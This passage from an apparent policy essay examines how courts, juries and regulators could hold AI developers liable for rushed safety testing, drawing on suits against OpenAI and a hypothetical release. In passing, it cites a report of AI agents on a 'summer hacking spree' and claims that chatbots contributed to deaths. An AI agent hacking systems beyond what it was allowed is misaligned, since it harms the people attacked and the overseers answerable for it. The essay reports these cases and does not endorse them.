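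In June 2026 Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI and Altman, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of carelessly introducing ChatGPT in a race to win the AI market. Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI told the public about reliability and children's safety. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts.

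No court appears to have decided whether a week was long enough to test GPT-4o. A judge moved twelve of the San Francisco cases towards joint handling after a hearing in January 2026, according to Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By June there were at least 18 cases, according to IBTimes UK. The families were still fighting over whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December, more than two and a half years after GPT-4o's launch. By then, OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT.

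The closest thing to a ruling comes from a suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI. The judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This early decision was about whether the case could continue. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury considered whether the company had been careless.

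### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that the developer breached that duty, and that the breach caused their injury. In American civil cases, they must usually show that each point is more likely than not. They don't have to prove that the developer knew the model was dangerous, because it may be enough that a careful developer would have found out.

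Claimants can get documents more easily than most outside reviewers can. Once a case reaches the stage called discovery, each side can demand the other's records and question its staff under oath. The example developer would have to produce its test plan, decision memo and messages about the rival's launch. It could withhold confidential advice from its lawyers, so claimants should watch for a company that copies lawyers into ordinary discussions of testing.

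The families' lawyers will also need expert witnesses to explain what better testing would have found. Under the federal rule and *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a judge should exclude an expert whose method is unreliable. The judge may ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives wrong answers and whether other specialists accept it. An expert could easily defend the 4.9% upper bound for 60 failed runs if the runs were independent. An estimate that a human trial catches 80% of dangerous models would be much harder to defend, because nobody has measured that rate.

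Jurors then have to judge the developer by what it should have known on day 10, even though they know what happened later. The bridge experiment described earlier suggests that telling them to ignore the outcome may not work. A judge can hold separate trials on whether the developer was careless and how much harm it caused, but jurors can usually guess that someone was hurt.

One helpful rule of evidence is that a claimant generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent. If the example developer ran all 300 tests on its next model, a jury could not treat this as an admission that it had been negligent in testing the last one. Without the rule, a company might hesitate to improve its testing while it was being sued. A regulator has no reason to ignore such improvements and may want to order them.

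### Proving that a missing test caused the harm

Causation is likely to be the hardest part of a case about a missing test. The claimant has to show that the test would have revealed the problem, that the developer would have acted on it, and that this would have prevented the injury.

Suppose a customer with no scientific training uses the example model's advice to make a toxin and injures 12 people. We then know that the model was dangerous. If the skipped tests catch 80% of dangerous models, and the extra safeguards would have worked 70% of the time, the chance that testing would have prevented the injuries is 56%. That is more likely than not, so the victims could win full compensation. If the tests catch only half of dangerous models, the chance falls to 35% and the victims get nothing. The developer might also argue that the customer could have used its rival's model instead. If there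 was a 30% chance that the rival's model would have worked, the 56% falls to 39%, and the victims again get nothing.

Small differences between the experts' estimates can therefore decide whether a developer pays full damages or none. The less reliable a test is, the harder it is to prove that skipping it caused harm, even when the developer skipped it for a bad reason.

The Raine case raises a similar problem. Tech Policy Press's account of the suit says OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations, in which users are most vulnerable, but apparently tested its safety almost entirely with single prompts. The evidence cited is OpenAI's safety report on a later model, GPT-5. If the criticism is right, several more months of the same testing might have missed the danger too. The family would do better to argue that a careful developer would have used different tests, and that the rush left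 no time to design them.

A developer may also argue that the person who committed the crime caused the harm. OpenAI is arguing a version of this in federal suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had used ChatGPT. It told the court that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that ChatGPT is not a product, which would defeat product liability claims (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants have amended their suits, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended suits too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

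The argument would be weaker in the example. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a third person's crime does not free a defendant from liability if the risk of that crime made the defendant's conduct careless. The developer had planned its tests because it feared someone might use the model to build a weapon. Its safety framework would show that it had foreseen this kind of crime, even if it could not have predicted who would commit it. A court could still decide that the developer owed no duty to strangers, which would end the case before a jury considered the tests.

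### Going to court before anyone is hurt

If nobody has been injured, there is normally no negligence claim. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone does not entitle people to damages in federal court. Such a risk can support a request for an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) if it is serious and imminent enough.

To get a temporary injunction before trial, a claimant in federal court has to meet four conditions from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008):

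- they are likely to win the case;
- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardship favours them; and
- the order is in the public interest.

In that case environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar because it might injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions it was asked to consider and said a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough.

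This test suits ordinary disputes better than unlikely disasters. In the example, the model had a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the expected loss was $500 million. A regulator could reasonably act on that, but a judge might well find that irreparable harm was not "likely". The claimant might also have to put up money to cover the developer's losses in case the order proved wrong. If those losses were $5 million a day, a 32-day order could require $160 million, which hardly any private claimant could provide.

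A state suing in its own courts can find it easier to get an injunction. *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a 1983 California case, applies when a public body sues to stop breaches of a law that expressly provides for injunctions. If the public body will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant then shows that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, the court weighs the two harms. The Unfair Competition Law provides for injunctions, so Bonta may be able to use this rule. He would still have to show a probable breach of the law, so a gap in a company's testing would not be enough by itself.

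The order also has to be clear enough for the company to follow and the judge to enforce. An order to "test the model properly" would be too vague, but a judge could enforce one that bars new customer access until the human trial is complete, or one that keeps agents being tested off the public internet. A judge can appoint an outside monitor to check compliance with a complicated order, though the monitor would need much the same skills as a regulator's examiners.

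### Regulator and court compared

| | Regulator | Court reviewing the regulator | Court hearing a claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before or after release | After the regulator decides | Usually after harm; earlier if someone seeks an injunction |
| Who starts the case | The regulator | The developer, or someone the decision injures | An injured person or a government |
| Information | Whatever the law lets it demand, plus its own tests | Mainly the regulator's file | Each side's documents and sworn testimony |
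| Expertise | Specialists, if it can hire them | A general judge | A general judge and often a jury, with experts from both sides |
| Standard | Set by statute; can be its own fresh judgment | Lawful and properly reasoned | Reasonable care or another legal duty |
| Burden of proof | Can fall on the developer | On the challenger | Usually on the claimant |
| Remedies | Conditions, restrictions, fines | Cancelling the decision or sending it back | Compensation, penalties, injunctions |
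| Speed | Days to months | Months to years | Usually years; days or weeks for an urgent order |
| Effect on later cases | Guidance that the regulator can revise | Can bind regulators and lower courts | Appeal rulings can bind; verdicts and settlements don't |

In practice, a court's review differs from a regulator's most in the information it can use. A court reviewing a regulator's decision normally looks only at what the regulator had in front of it. If the human trial produced a bad result on day 90, the court would not use it to judge a decision from day 10. This protects the regulator from being judged in hindsight, but it also means the court won't learn what the developer left out of the file.

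Claimants who sue a developer can seek information it has not disclosed. California's investigation of OpenAI shows why they might need to. Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, although IBTimes UK puts it in October. He alleges that OpenAI handed over little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports a further claim that the company withheld details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has cooperated. If the case reaches discovery, a judge can examine each refusal to hand over information and punish the company for any that the law does not excuse.

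### Three answers about the example release

Suppose a regulator can approve or block releases. The example developer sends it the results of the 60 runs and admits that no novices have tried the model, but leaves out its testing team's request for more time. Two outside specialists tell the regulator that the model's advice is probably too vague for a novice to follow. The regulator approves the release on day 10, on condition that the developer completes the human trial by day 32.

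An opponent with the right to sue challenges the approval. The judge would have preferred to wait for the trial, but she has to decide only whether the approval was lawful. She upholds it because the regulator saw the gap in the evidence, explained why it could decide anyway and set a deadline. She might also have upheld a decision to block the release if the regulator had explained that nothing else in the file showed how novices would do. Two opposite decisions can both be lawful on the same evidence, so a court victory doesn't show that a developer's testing was adequate.

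The poisoning happens on day 25, and the 12 victims sue. Their lawyers find the testing team's request, and messages in which managers say the real reason for stopping was the rival's launch. The jury applies the Hand formula, or a looser version in the judge's words. If the delay would have cost $160 million, the jury can find that a careful developer would have waited. If it would have cost $320 million, the victims will probably lose, unless they can show that a cheaper precaution, such as vetting customers, would have been enough. In either case, they must also prove causation.

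A regulator can allow a release, a judge can find the approval lawful, and a jury can find the developer negligent, without any of them making a mistake. The regulator has to predict the danger from incomplete evidence. The judge decides only whether the regulator acted lawfully, while the jury sees more evidence than the regulator did and considers one injury that has already happened.

If nobody is hurt, there is no negligence trial, however badly the developer behaved. This is the main reason a lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of how well a company tests its models.

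A regulator's approval might protect the developer from lawsuits, depending on the statute. In American law, following safety regulations is usually evidence of care but not a complete defence, though Congress can change that. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked state-law claims about its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not block a claim that the warning was inadequate. A legislature that creates an AI regulator should say whether the regulator's approval blocks lawsuits. Blocking them would be risky when the regulator relies on the developer's own account of its tests, because the developer could gain immunity by leaving out the worst evidence.

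### How much to leave to the courts

There is a good case for relying more on lawsuits. Courts don't need to hire 130 examiners to watch every release. They can address a danger that no rule mentions, and a jury is less likely than a small specialist agency to grow close to the industry. Discovery can uncover messages that a company would not volunteer.

Liability would also give the developer more reason to test. In the earlier example, it bore only a tenth of the possible damage, and the missing tests were worthless to it. If it expected to pay for all the damage, it would have the same reason to run them as everyone else. Liability would also let it choose how to test, which is useful while specialists still disagree about which tests work.

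A developer can't pay for more damage than it is worth, and insurance may not cover the rest. Victims may also be unable to trace a weapon to a model or prove that a test would have stopped it. These problems lower what the developer expects to pay. If a victim has a one in four chance of winning, even a rich developer would expect to bear only a quarter of the loss. In the earlier example, that is too little for a flagged result to change its decision.

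Lawsuits are also slow and can end in a settlement, which may help a family but leave other developers without a public answer on how much testing the law requires. Separate cases in Florida, California and elsewhere could produce conflicting orders about the same model. A company that expects to be sued may avoid running a test that could produce damaging evidence. It may also discourage staff from writing down their doubts, though a legal duty to keep records would reduce this problem.

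When a missing test concerns biological weapons or another harm that money can't repair, a regulator should decide before release whether the test can wait. Courts are better suited to compensating people and uncovering what the developer knew, and they can keep the regulator within the law. Even after an approval, the developer should know it could still be held liable, because that gives it a reason to show the regulator unfavorable evidence too.
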